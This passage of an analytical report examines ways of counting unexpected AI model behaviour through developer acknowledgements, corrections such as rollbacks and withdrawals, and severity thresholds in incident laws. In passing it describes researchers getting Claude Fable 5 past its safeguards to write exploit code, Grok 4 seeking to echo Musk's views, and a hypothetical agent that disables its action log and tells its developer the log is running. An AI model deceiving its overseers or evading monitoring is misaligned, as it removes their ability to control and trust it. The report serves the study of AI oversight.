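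Responses also seem to depend on who suffered the harm. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft responded with a blog post when Tay harmed users, but launched an official probe within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. They call the evidence for this pattern tentative, and it rests on few cases. They also found no responses to incidents in which another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. If more people start using a model through other companies' products, the number of acknowledgements could fall even if the model surprises its users just as often.

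### What the fall in transparency scores shows

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. If developers are disclosing less in general, they may also be acknowledging fewer surprises, and a falling count of acknowledged surprises would then be weak evidence of better testing.

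There is some evidence that AI companies are becoming more secretive. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports about themselves, down from 74% the year before. Seven of the nine companies that the index covered in both years scored lower in 2025, and OpenAI dropped from 49 to 35.

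The drop of about 17 points is hard to interpret, though, because Wan and colleagues changed the test between the two years. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), also advised readers to interpret the fall with care because the criteria had changed.

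The most relevant part of the index is a group of seven indicators on monitoring after deployment. They include whether a company discloses misuse and major security incidents involving its model, and whether it summarises user feedback. Companies earned 43% of the available points on average. IBM earned all of them and OpenAI 71%, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Wan and colleagues introduced this group in 2025, so it can't show whether such disclosure has increased or decreased. Because companies differ so much in what they disclose, it is risky to compare them by counting acknowledgements. The companies with no points might appear to have the fewest surprises because they disclose so little.

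Outsiders would also struggle to check many admissions. Only four of the 13 companies tested their flagship models for risks before release and published the results at the time of release. If one of the others later says its tests missed something, researchers have little to check that claim against.

### How disclosure can create a trend

Let *N* be the number of real surprises in one generation of models, and let *p* be the probability that the developer acknowledges any one of them. The expected number of acknowledged surprises is

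*A* = *p* × *N*.

Suppose that two generations each produce 20 real surprises. The developer acknowledges each one with probability 0.15 in the older generation and 0.40 in the newer one. The expected counts are

0.15 × 20 = 3 and 0.40 × 20 = 8.

The count has more than doubled, although the number of real surprises has not changed. If better testing halved the number of real surprises in the newer generation to 10, the expected count would still rise from 3 to 4. At the new rate of disclosure, the expected count would drop below 3 only if there were fewer than 7.5 real surprises.

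The changes OpenAI announced after the April update could have a similar effect. The company promised better evaluations, which should reduce *N*, and fuller communication about its updates, which could raise *p*. If both changes worked, the number of acknowledgements might rise, fall or stay the same, and the count alone would not be enough to tell how much either had achieved.

A count of acknowledged surprises can also mislead by falling while the total rises. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024. Incidents are not the same as surprises, but the arithmetic is similar. If the share of incidents that developers acknowledged had fallen by more than about 36% over the same period, the number of acknowledged incidents would have declined.

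Small counts also vary by chance. If there are 20 real surprises and the developer acknowledges each one independently with probability 0.15, it will acknowledge one or none about 18% of the time and five or more about 17% of the time. The count could therefore rise from one to five without any change in the models or the developer's openness.

If researchers knew *p*, they could divide the count by it to estimate *N*. They usually don't know it, because nobody outside the company has a list of the surprises it hasn't disclosed. They could collect events from another source, such as users' reports, and calculate the share that the developer acknowledged. That would reveal large changes in openness about events that users had noticed, but not about events that only the developer had seen.

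### Whether legal duties would solve the problem

Governments could leave developers less choice by requiring them to report certain events. Evidence from the AIID suggests that outside pressure can work. Richards and colleagues looked at seven incidents with responses where the same organisation had developed the system, deployed it and harmed its users. In three of them, legislators had held the organisation to account, including under existing trading and data laws. The responses in the other four were mostly insubstantial. Seven cases are very few, but they support the idea that some companies explain themselves only when they have to.

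A legal duty to report incidents would improve a count of acknowledgements only if the reports became public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "external reporting" as part of the company's process for critical safety incidents, but this could include confidential reports to a regulator. Wan and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act requires little public-facing transparency from developers of foundation models. The accompanying Code of Practice encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but does not oblige them to. A regulator could solve this by publishing the reports, or at least their number and type.

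A legal duty to report only serious harm might not cover a personality change like the one in April 2025, and OpenAI would then have remained free to publish nothing more after its first post. A developer could also comply with a duty to report what happened without revealing whether its tests had missed the behaviour. To produce admissions, a reporting form would have to require the developer to state what it had tested before release and what it had expected from the results.

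Even a well-designed duty would interrupt the series. When it took effect, *p* would rise for the events it covered, and the count would probably rise too. Researchers could compare releases made under the same duty more fairly, as long as companies complied to a similar degree. They could not compare those releases with earlier ones unless developers also disclosed surprises from before the duty took effect.

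## Counting rollbacks, hotfixes and other corrections

A developer that doesn't disclose a surprise may still have to fix it. The next candidate rule therefore counts an event as a surprise if the developer changed or withdrew the release because of it. The change might be a *rollback*, which restores an earlier version, or a *hotfix*, a small, urgent repair to the current one.

The words "because of it" are important. Developers often change their products to save money, obey the law or add features, so a count of every change would mostly measure engineering activity.

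### A ladder of corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams list five classes of possible corrections in *Deployment Corrections*: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. Shutdown ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it. They were planning for catastrophes, so they concentrated on ways of restricting access. Their list mentions a return to an earlier version only in passing and leaves out edits to the system prompt.

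In a more recent set of categories for the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor sort responses to an incident into containment, correction, investigation, accountability, redress and governance change. Suspending a system is containment, and updating a model is correction. The other four categories are mostly irrelevant here, because responses such as fines and refunds don't change the product. Atherton and McGregor also require a response to be tied to the incident or to a clearly defined group of incidents, which rules out general policy announcements.

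The ladder below draws on both lists and adds the prompt edit. The cheapest action comes first.

| Action | What it costs the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt edit | A few lines of text | xAI's repair of Grok 4 in July 2025 |
| Added filter | The filter also blocks some harmless requests | Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Usage limit | Customers get less of what they pay for | A cap on prompts per hour, in an invented scenario from *Deployment Corrections* |
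| Feature pause | Users lose one function | Google's pause of Gemini's images of people in February 2024 |
| Rollback | Users lose the newer version's improvements too | OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Users lose the whole product, and applications built on it may break | Meta's removal of its model Galactica after three days, because it made things up |

The order is approximate, since rolling back a two-day-old update may be less disruptive than pausing a feature that millions of people use. One event can lead to several actions, as when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the older version. That should count as one event, recorded at the highest rung the behaviour itself led to.

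Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them (71%). This figure is not directly comparable with the 5.8% of incidents for which Richards and colleagues found a response from the organisation responsible, because it is a share of articles rather than incidents, and because Popchanovska and colleagues count lawsuits, fines and a category called "Avoidance & Denial" as responses. The share of articles that report a change to the product is probably much lower than 71%.

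### Gemini and Grok

Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024) reported the pause on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, after critics including Elon Musk had attacked the company over historically inaccurate pictures. The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

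The rule is easy to apply here because Raghavan describes the behaviour and says that Google turned the function off because of it. It is harder to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the app around it. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model or instructions that the app added to users' requests, and Raghavan doesn't say which. A researcher can record that the fault lay inside the product, but attributing all of it to the model would be a guess.

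xAI, Musk's AI company, was more specific about Grok, its chatbot, which answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 the bot published antisemitic messages. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI had updated some code late on 7 July and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

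But on 9 July, Musk had blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a fault in the model. Someone who classified the case that day would probably have chosen a different category from someone who waited for the apology.

xAI corrected a separate problem with its Grok 4 model the same month. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral joke about itself. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and tried to agree. xAI responded by changing the prompts. The fault was in how the model reasoned, and the repair was a few lines of text. On X, old instructions had caused the trouble, and xAI took the whole bot offline. The type of repair is therefore a poor guide to the type of fault, and a record needs a separate field for each.

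### Claude's serving software

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers although the models themselves had not changed. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), there were three bugs in the software that runs the models:

- One sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
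- Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.
- The third sometimes threw away the most probable next word while Claude was writing.

Anthropic began deploying a fix for the first bug on 4 September and rolled back the changes behind the other two between 2 and 12 September. No test of Sonnet 4 before its release could have found a bug that engineers introduced later. But Anthropic also checks changes to its serving software, using benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial groups, and these checks missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. These bugs should therefore count in a measure of whether users get fewer unpleasant surprises from Claude, but not in a measure of whether developers have become better at testing models.

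The AI Incident Database would normally exclude the whole episode for lack of documented harm, but a count of corrections can include it.

The number of corrections a researcher counts depends on when they read the record. In an August notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported a rollback and a single problem, which had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded on 12 September that the company had found the causes and deployed "mitigations for each", but the full explanation followed only on 17 September.

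A second round of complaints, this time about the programming tool Claude Code, led to another postmortem in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three changes, but their causes were of different kinds.

The first was Anthropic's deliberate choice on 4 March to lower the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits. Customers disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The company had known roughly how the product would behave but had misjudged what people wanted.

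The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. A change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour without use, cleared it again at every turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions available to it. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

The third was an instruction in the system prompt, added on 16 April, to keep final answers to at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

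Anthropic covered the three changes in one document, but a rule that counts them all the same way would hide that one was a choice customers disliked and the other two were faults that testing did not catch.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it for every user on 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. This counts as a withdrawal, the most drastic correction on the ladder. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the suspension to US export controls, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The immediate cause was therefore outside the product.

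An earlier model behaviour was involved, though. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that several weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

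The episode therefore includes a withdrawal made for legal reasons and a classifier added because of the model's behaviour. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms that access returned. Someone counting carelessly would include the suspension because it was so visible and overlook the classifier.

Even the classifier is doubtful evidence of a surprise. Anthropic wrote at launch that making any model fully resistant to such techniques was probably impossible. It expected people to find some, although it had not predicted this one.

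### Corrections that no surprise caused

Routine retirements are the clearest false positives. OpenAI has announced that it will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes the company's explanation that it generally retires models that are two generations old, which frees computing power for newer ones. Many users are unhappy, and one threatened to cancel a subscription, but nothing the model did led to its removal. If every withdrawal counted as a surprise, a developer with a regular retirement schedule would record one for each generation.

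Policy changes are harder to separate out. The day after Fable 5's launch, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company was retreating from hidden restrictions that researchers and developers had called "secret sabotage". The restrictions surprised customers but not the company, which had imposed them itself. The same is true of the lower reasoning setting in Claude Code, at least with regard to the model's behaviour. A researcher who wants to exclude such reversals should also require a disavowal.

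Developers sometimes make corrections as a precaution. During the 2025 episode, Anthropic could not reproduce its third bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. This was sensible, but Sonnet 4 may never have had the bug. If cautious developers roll back changes on weaker evidence than careless developers do, they will look worse when rollbacks are counted.

### Surprises that leave no correction behind

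Some corrections happen without an announcement. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that one version of their serving software occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they wrote a workaround. Anthropic described this in its September 2025 postmortem because removing the workaround had exposed a deeper bug. It said it doesn't typically share this level of technical detail about its infrastructure. Without the deeper bug, outsiders might never have learned about the December workaround.

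Such *silent patches* are a serious problem for the rule because the developer can choose to make them. Users may notice a change in a model's answers, but they rarely know whether it comes from a repair, an experiment or normal variation. In both of its episodes, Anthropic itself had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

Published system prompts make some corrections easier to count. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee and reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out. Outsiders could see the instruction because xAI left its prompts open to inspection, but they could not have seen a change to the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training.

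Developers often cannot roll back a model with open weights, which anyone can download. O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude these models from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can publish a repaired version, which would count as a correction, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have. Counting withdrawals will therefore make open models look more predictable than models whose developers control access, even if surprises are equally common in both.

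Other surprises go uncorrected because fixing them costs too much or nobody considers them bad enough. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) advises developers to set thresholds for corrections, but two companies can set different ones, so the same odd behaviour might count as a surprise at only one of them. The rule also doesn't cover a model shelved before launch, such as the one OpenAI had planned for October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

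### Cheaper corrections and more of them

A developer usually corrects a problem when the harm from leaving it alone would outweigh the effort of repairing it. If repairs become easier, the developer will fix smaller problems, and the number of corrections can rise without any increase in surprises.

Suppose one generation of models produces 20 surprises, numbered from mildest to most severe, and leaving each one uncorrected would cost the developer as many units as its number. If a correction costs 15 units, the developer corrects only the five surprises numbered 16 to 20. In the next generation, better testing removes every odd-numbered surprise, leaving ten, and the cost of a correction falls to 5 units. The developer now corrects the eight surprises numbered 6, 8, 10 and so on up to 20. Corrections have risen from five to eight even though the number of surprises has halved.

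Withdrawals may become rarer as prompt edits become more common, even if models surprise people as much as before. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once many applications depended on them. Counting each type of correction separately would show a shift from withdrawals to prompt edits, but the researcher would still have to estimate how much of it came from changes in how hard each correction is to make.

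Frequent updates can also hide corrections, because a developer can put a repair into the next scheduled update and never describe it as one. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free version on 7 October 2026 and replaced it with an updated version on 29 October. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the update was meant to give shorter answers with less flattery. The update may have been a response to something the earlier version did in use, or a planned change of style. The article includes no statement from OpenAI that settles which it was.

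The Luna update also shows that a correction can make a model worse in other ways. OpenAI reported higher rates of factual error for the new version than for its predecessor on all six of its measures, although the rates were still below those of the August model. The average length of answers to a set of health questions fell by about 12%, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published these results with the release, so the decline did not surprise the company. If a later update reverses the decline, the rule will count that correction even though OpenAI had already measured the problem.

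### Are actions harder to fake than statements?

Supporters of the rule can point out that corrections cost money. Disabling a popular feature disappoints customers and helps competitors, while an apology takes little effort. Google had no obvious reason to stop Gemini from drawing people unless it believed that something was badly wrong. Outsiders can also check whether a function still works, without trusting the company.

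This is a good argument for counting feature pauses, rollbacks and withdrawals. It is much weaker for prompt edits, which cost almost nothing and could be made for show. Even an expensive correction proves only that the developer had a strong reason to act. That reason might be a government order, as with Fable 5, or public anger about a behaviour the developer had noticed in testing and decided to tolerate.

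The larger difficulty is that outsiders usually learn the reason for an action from the company's own statement. They could see that Grok had stopped replying, but they depended on xAI to learn that old instructions had caused the posts. A company can make a real correction and give a false or incomplete explanation for it. The rule therefore depends on acknowledgements more than it first appears to. It does establish that the product changed on a particular date, which gives researchers something specific to ask the company about.

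### A minimum test

A usable rule should require at least three things before it counts a correction:

1. The change to the product has a date, or a short range of dates.
2. The developer names a behaviour of the released product as the cause.
3. A source explicitly connects that change to that behaviour.

Applied to the cases above, the test gives these results:

| Change | Where the cause lay | Result |
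|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Tuning of the feature, and an over-cautious model | Passes |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by a code update | Passes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Model | Passes |
| Claude, September 2025 | Serving software | Passes for each of the three bugs |
| Rollback on Sonnet 4, September 2025 | Suspected serving bug, never reproduced | Fails the second requirement |
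| Claude Code, April 2026 | A default setting, a caching bug and a prompt | Passes for all three changes |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Export controls | Fails the second requirement |
| New classifier for Fable 5, June 2026 | A gap in the safeguards | Passes |
| GPT-6 Luna update, October 2026 | Not stated | Fails the third requirement |
| Retirement of GPT-5.6, December 2026 | Computing capacity | Fails the second requirement |

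xAI's February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt is a borderline case. Users had found a bad instruction in the prompt, and xAI removed it because they complained. On a strict reading, the edit counts only if there is also an answer that the instruction distorted, since the test requires a behaviour. A lenient reading accepts the instruction itself as enough evidence of how Grok would behave. Researchers can use either reading if they choose it before counting and apply it to every developer.

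The test will miss silent patches because they have no public explanation, so its count of corrections is a minimum. It will also count the change to Claude Code's default reasoning setting, even though Anthropic had largely measured the effect in advance. Requiring a disavowal as well would exclude that case, but the test would still count a fault that the developer had found in testing, released anyway and repaired after complaints.

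## Counting only events above a severity threshold

A severity criterion counts an event only if the harm was severe enough. Under a corrections rule, a chatbot that took its surname from an internet joke and an agent that shut down a hospital's computers would count equally, as long as the developer fixed both. Many people would rather leave out the chatbot incident.

One way to set the threshold is by kind of harm, for instance by counting every death but not hurt feelings. Another is to have someone rate each event, say from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for a catastrophe, and count those rated 4 or higher. Laws mostly go by kind of harm, which suits a company that has only days to decide whether it must report something. Scores suit researchers who want to compare hundreds of events. The two methods overlap, because when a law covers "serious" harm to property, someone still has to decide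 how much damage is serious.

### What the OECD and the laws count

Perset and Aranda define the *serious AI incident* and the *AI disaster* as two levels above the OECD's ordinary AI incident. The EU's AI Act separately defines a "serious incident". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable general-purpose models, uses the term "critical safety incident", which New York's RAISE Act has also adopted. The table summarises the OECD's wording and the legal definitions that Sidhu and colleagues quote.

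| Term | What reaches the threshold | Can it count before anyone is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: serious AI incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | No. The OECD calls this a serious AI hazard |
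| OECD: AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | No |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Generally no |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Death or bodily injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights; death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | Yes, in the case of deception |
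| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California | Yes, in the case of deception |

The OECD's definition covers only *serious* violations of rights, but the EU definition's clause on fundamental rights has no such limit. That makes the clause broad and hard to apply, and two careful people could easily reach different answers. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer would first have to list all the relevant obligations, work out what would infringe each one, and then find signs of it in its own data.

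California's definition of "catastrophic risk" has a much clearer threshold. According to Gomez and colleagues, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. They give the example that this excludes a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's law applied a similar threshold to all safety incidents, tying them to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. If a thief stole a model's weights and used the model to injure one person, the incident would fall far below that threshold, but the final law would cover it. A researcher who took "the RAISE definition" from an article about the earlier version would be using a very different rule.

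### Deception without a victim

SB 53's deception clause applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Suppose an agent working in a company's network turns off the log of its actions and then tells its developer that the log is running. An engineer notices within the hour, and nobody is harmed. This could be a critical safety incident in California if it shows a large enough increase in risk. The OECD would call it a hazard at most. It would probably not be a serious incident in the EU unless the agent had also infringed someone's fundamental rights.

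California's choice has a clear advantage for counting surprises. Few behaviours would alarm a developer more than its model deceiving it, and waiting for a death would leave such cases out. Gomez and colleagues also argue for acting before harm occurs, because a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but have no way of seeing what that person does next. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

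Using a severity threshold can make the count harder to reproduce. People can usually agree that someone has died, but whether an hour without a log "materially" increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and the developer is the first to make it.

### Who has to report, and who can read the reports

In the EU, providers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. In California, the limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

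California's duty has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's starts in 2027. In the EU, the schedule of 2, 10 and 15 days covers high-risk AI systems. The Digital Omnibus amendments have postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report "without undue delay", but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that they have no fixed deadline.

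Other countries' requirements are less clear. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, write that as of May 2026 no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. But the survey of twenty jurisdictions, which includes the EU, found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, three of them in Israel. The survey probably uses a broader definition of a reporting provision.

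No regulator appears to have published a total yet. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report from 1 January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. In the EU, nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

Even California's annual report will be of limited use for counting surprises per release. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and CalMatters (2025) expects that readers won't learn which models were involved. A researcher could see that critical incidents fell from one year to the next, but not whether one developer's new model was responsible.

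### Scoring incidents with a language model

Researchers who want graded severity scores can use the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced an early set of labels for it, with two annotators classifying each incident independently. The AIID's *CSETv0* lists 46 of about 100 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. The scale includes near harm, so an accident that almost killed a few people could be rated severe even if no one was hurt. The same accident would generally fall outside the EU's definition.

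CSET's later framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023), left the severity and spread of harm to future versions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the whole AIID, therefore added its own measurable criteria to the harm categories it took from CSET.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads the reports about an incident, summarises them and identifies the harms (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only the structured list of harms. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong classifications. The tracker originally had ten categories of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement. It now has 13, each with five severity levels, after the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm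 and child sexual exploitation.

These levels only rank events within a category. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, and Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Averaging the scores would assume that the steps are equal, but counting events above a threshold relies only on the order of the levels, as long as the rule states which categories it uses.

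In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) warn that a high concentration index does not by itself mean greater severity. They applied measures of inequality to the tracker's data and found the highest concentration in environmental harm, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels. It would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and it is 0.461 for environmental harm because almost every rating is a 1.

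### What the severity scores show over time

The tracker's charts suggest that reported harm is getting worse. In the category of toxic and malicious content, the number of "negligible" ratings has fallen each year for seven years. In an older version of the tracker, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories has increased every year since 2012, and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

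But these charts cover every incident in the AIID, and the mix of incidents has changed. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A "negligible" rating can mean that nobody reported harm of that type. A database with more deepfakes and fewer faulty hiring tools will therefore have fewer negligible ratings for malicious content, even if the average deepfake does no more damage than before.

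The proportion of incidents that people caused on purpose also rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the "malicious actors" group grew as a share of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories. Much of this is fraud and manipulation, which developers have been warning about for years, so the rising line is not good evidence that surprises are increasing.

### How far to trust the scores

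In early spot-checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a human would have given. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each rated ten incidents in ten harm categories, using only the original reports. The researchers measured agreement between the reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with a heavier penalty for large disagreements. Agreement on severity was 0.31, which usually counts as only "fair".

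The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed ones. On severity, several models matched the agreed ratings at least as closely as the two reviewers had matched each other. This is encouraging for automating the work, but the reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31, so a model can equal it and still disagree with experts a good deal. The comparison also covered only ten incidents, and the project has still not completed a systematic validation study, according to its main page, *How is AI harming us?*.

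Rating errors distort the count more when severe events are rare. In a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, Giudici and colleagues found 1,166 rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 rated 5. If a rater correctly identifies 10 severe events but also puts 1% of 1,000 mild events above the threshold, the count doubles to 20. If the rater becomes more accurate the next year, the count could fall by half even if the numbers of mild and severe events stay the same.

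The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, which should make the ratings more reliable. Anyone comparing generations should then use the new ratings for both, rather than compare them with a chart saved from the old version.

### The same behaviour with different luck

Suppose a chatbot recommends the same dangerously high dose of a child's medicine to two parents. One checks the packet and catches the error, but the other gives the child that dose. The model made the same mistake in both conversations, but only the second can pass a threshold of serious harm to health.

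The expected number of severe events is roughly

*S* = *E* × *q* × *h*,

where *E* is exposure (the amount of use), *q* is how often the behaviour occurs, and *h* is the chance that one occurrence leads to severe harm. Better testing mostly affects *q*. If people have 100 million conversations with an older model, it gives a dangerous dose once per million conversations, and one such answer in 50 leads to serious harm, then *S* = 2. In the next generation, testers cut the error to once per two million conversations, but use triples. There are now 150 dangerous answers, and *S* = 3. If people also trust the new model more and check half as often, so that *h* doubles, *S* becomes 6.

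Self-driving cars are a rare case where researchers can measure exposure. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents from the AIID. The number per month rose very slightly over time, but the number per million autonomous miles driven in California fell over the four years with mileage data. Neither trend was statistically significant. When they weighted incidents by severity, the trend was upward (p = 0.078), and they suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact. This is weak evidence, since only three of the 75 incidents were worse than minor.

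Severity can also take a long time to establish. The average delay before a report in the self-driving study was 170 days, although the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A victim may die months after an accident, or a court may decide years later how much money a company lost. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats uncertainty about severity and the extent of harm as unavoidable in incident reporting. If counting stops 90 days after release, recent models will tend to look safer than old ones whose cases have had time to develop. It would be fairer to compare what people knew about each model at the same age.

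### Small harms to many people

Gomez and colleagues built a set of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and tried them on ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden events with one clear cause, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack by a state. They worked less well for harms that build up over time, including non-consensual deepfakes from Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, and psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

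When the researchers applied the scale's measurable descriptions, neither case reached level 4, "severe", in any single category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no method for combining those scores. The cases met the criteria only because the criteria allowed the researchers to group related events and assess them together. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gomez and colleagues rated the deepfakes 4 to 5 in aggregate, so the result depends heavily on the method of aggregation.

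The official definitions differ on whether events can be counted together. The OECD's covers a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. SB 53 refers to a single incident. The MIT tracker also rates incidents one at a time, and the project acknowledges that it does not capture diffuse harms such as job losses across an economy.

Financial regulation offers a middle way. Under the EU's rules on digital resilience, banks and similar firms must combine related technical incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds are much lower than California's, and include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and more than €100,000 in losses. A rule like this would catch many events that each do a little harm to many people. For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in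 the rate. Such a change is hard to record in a list of events for each release, though the approach may be good regulation.

### Severe events that everyone expected

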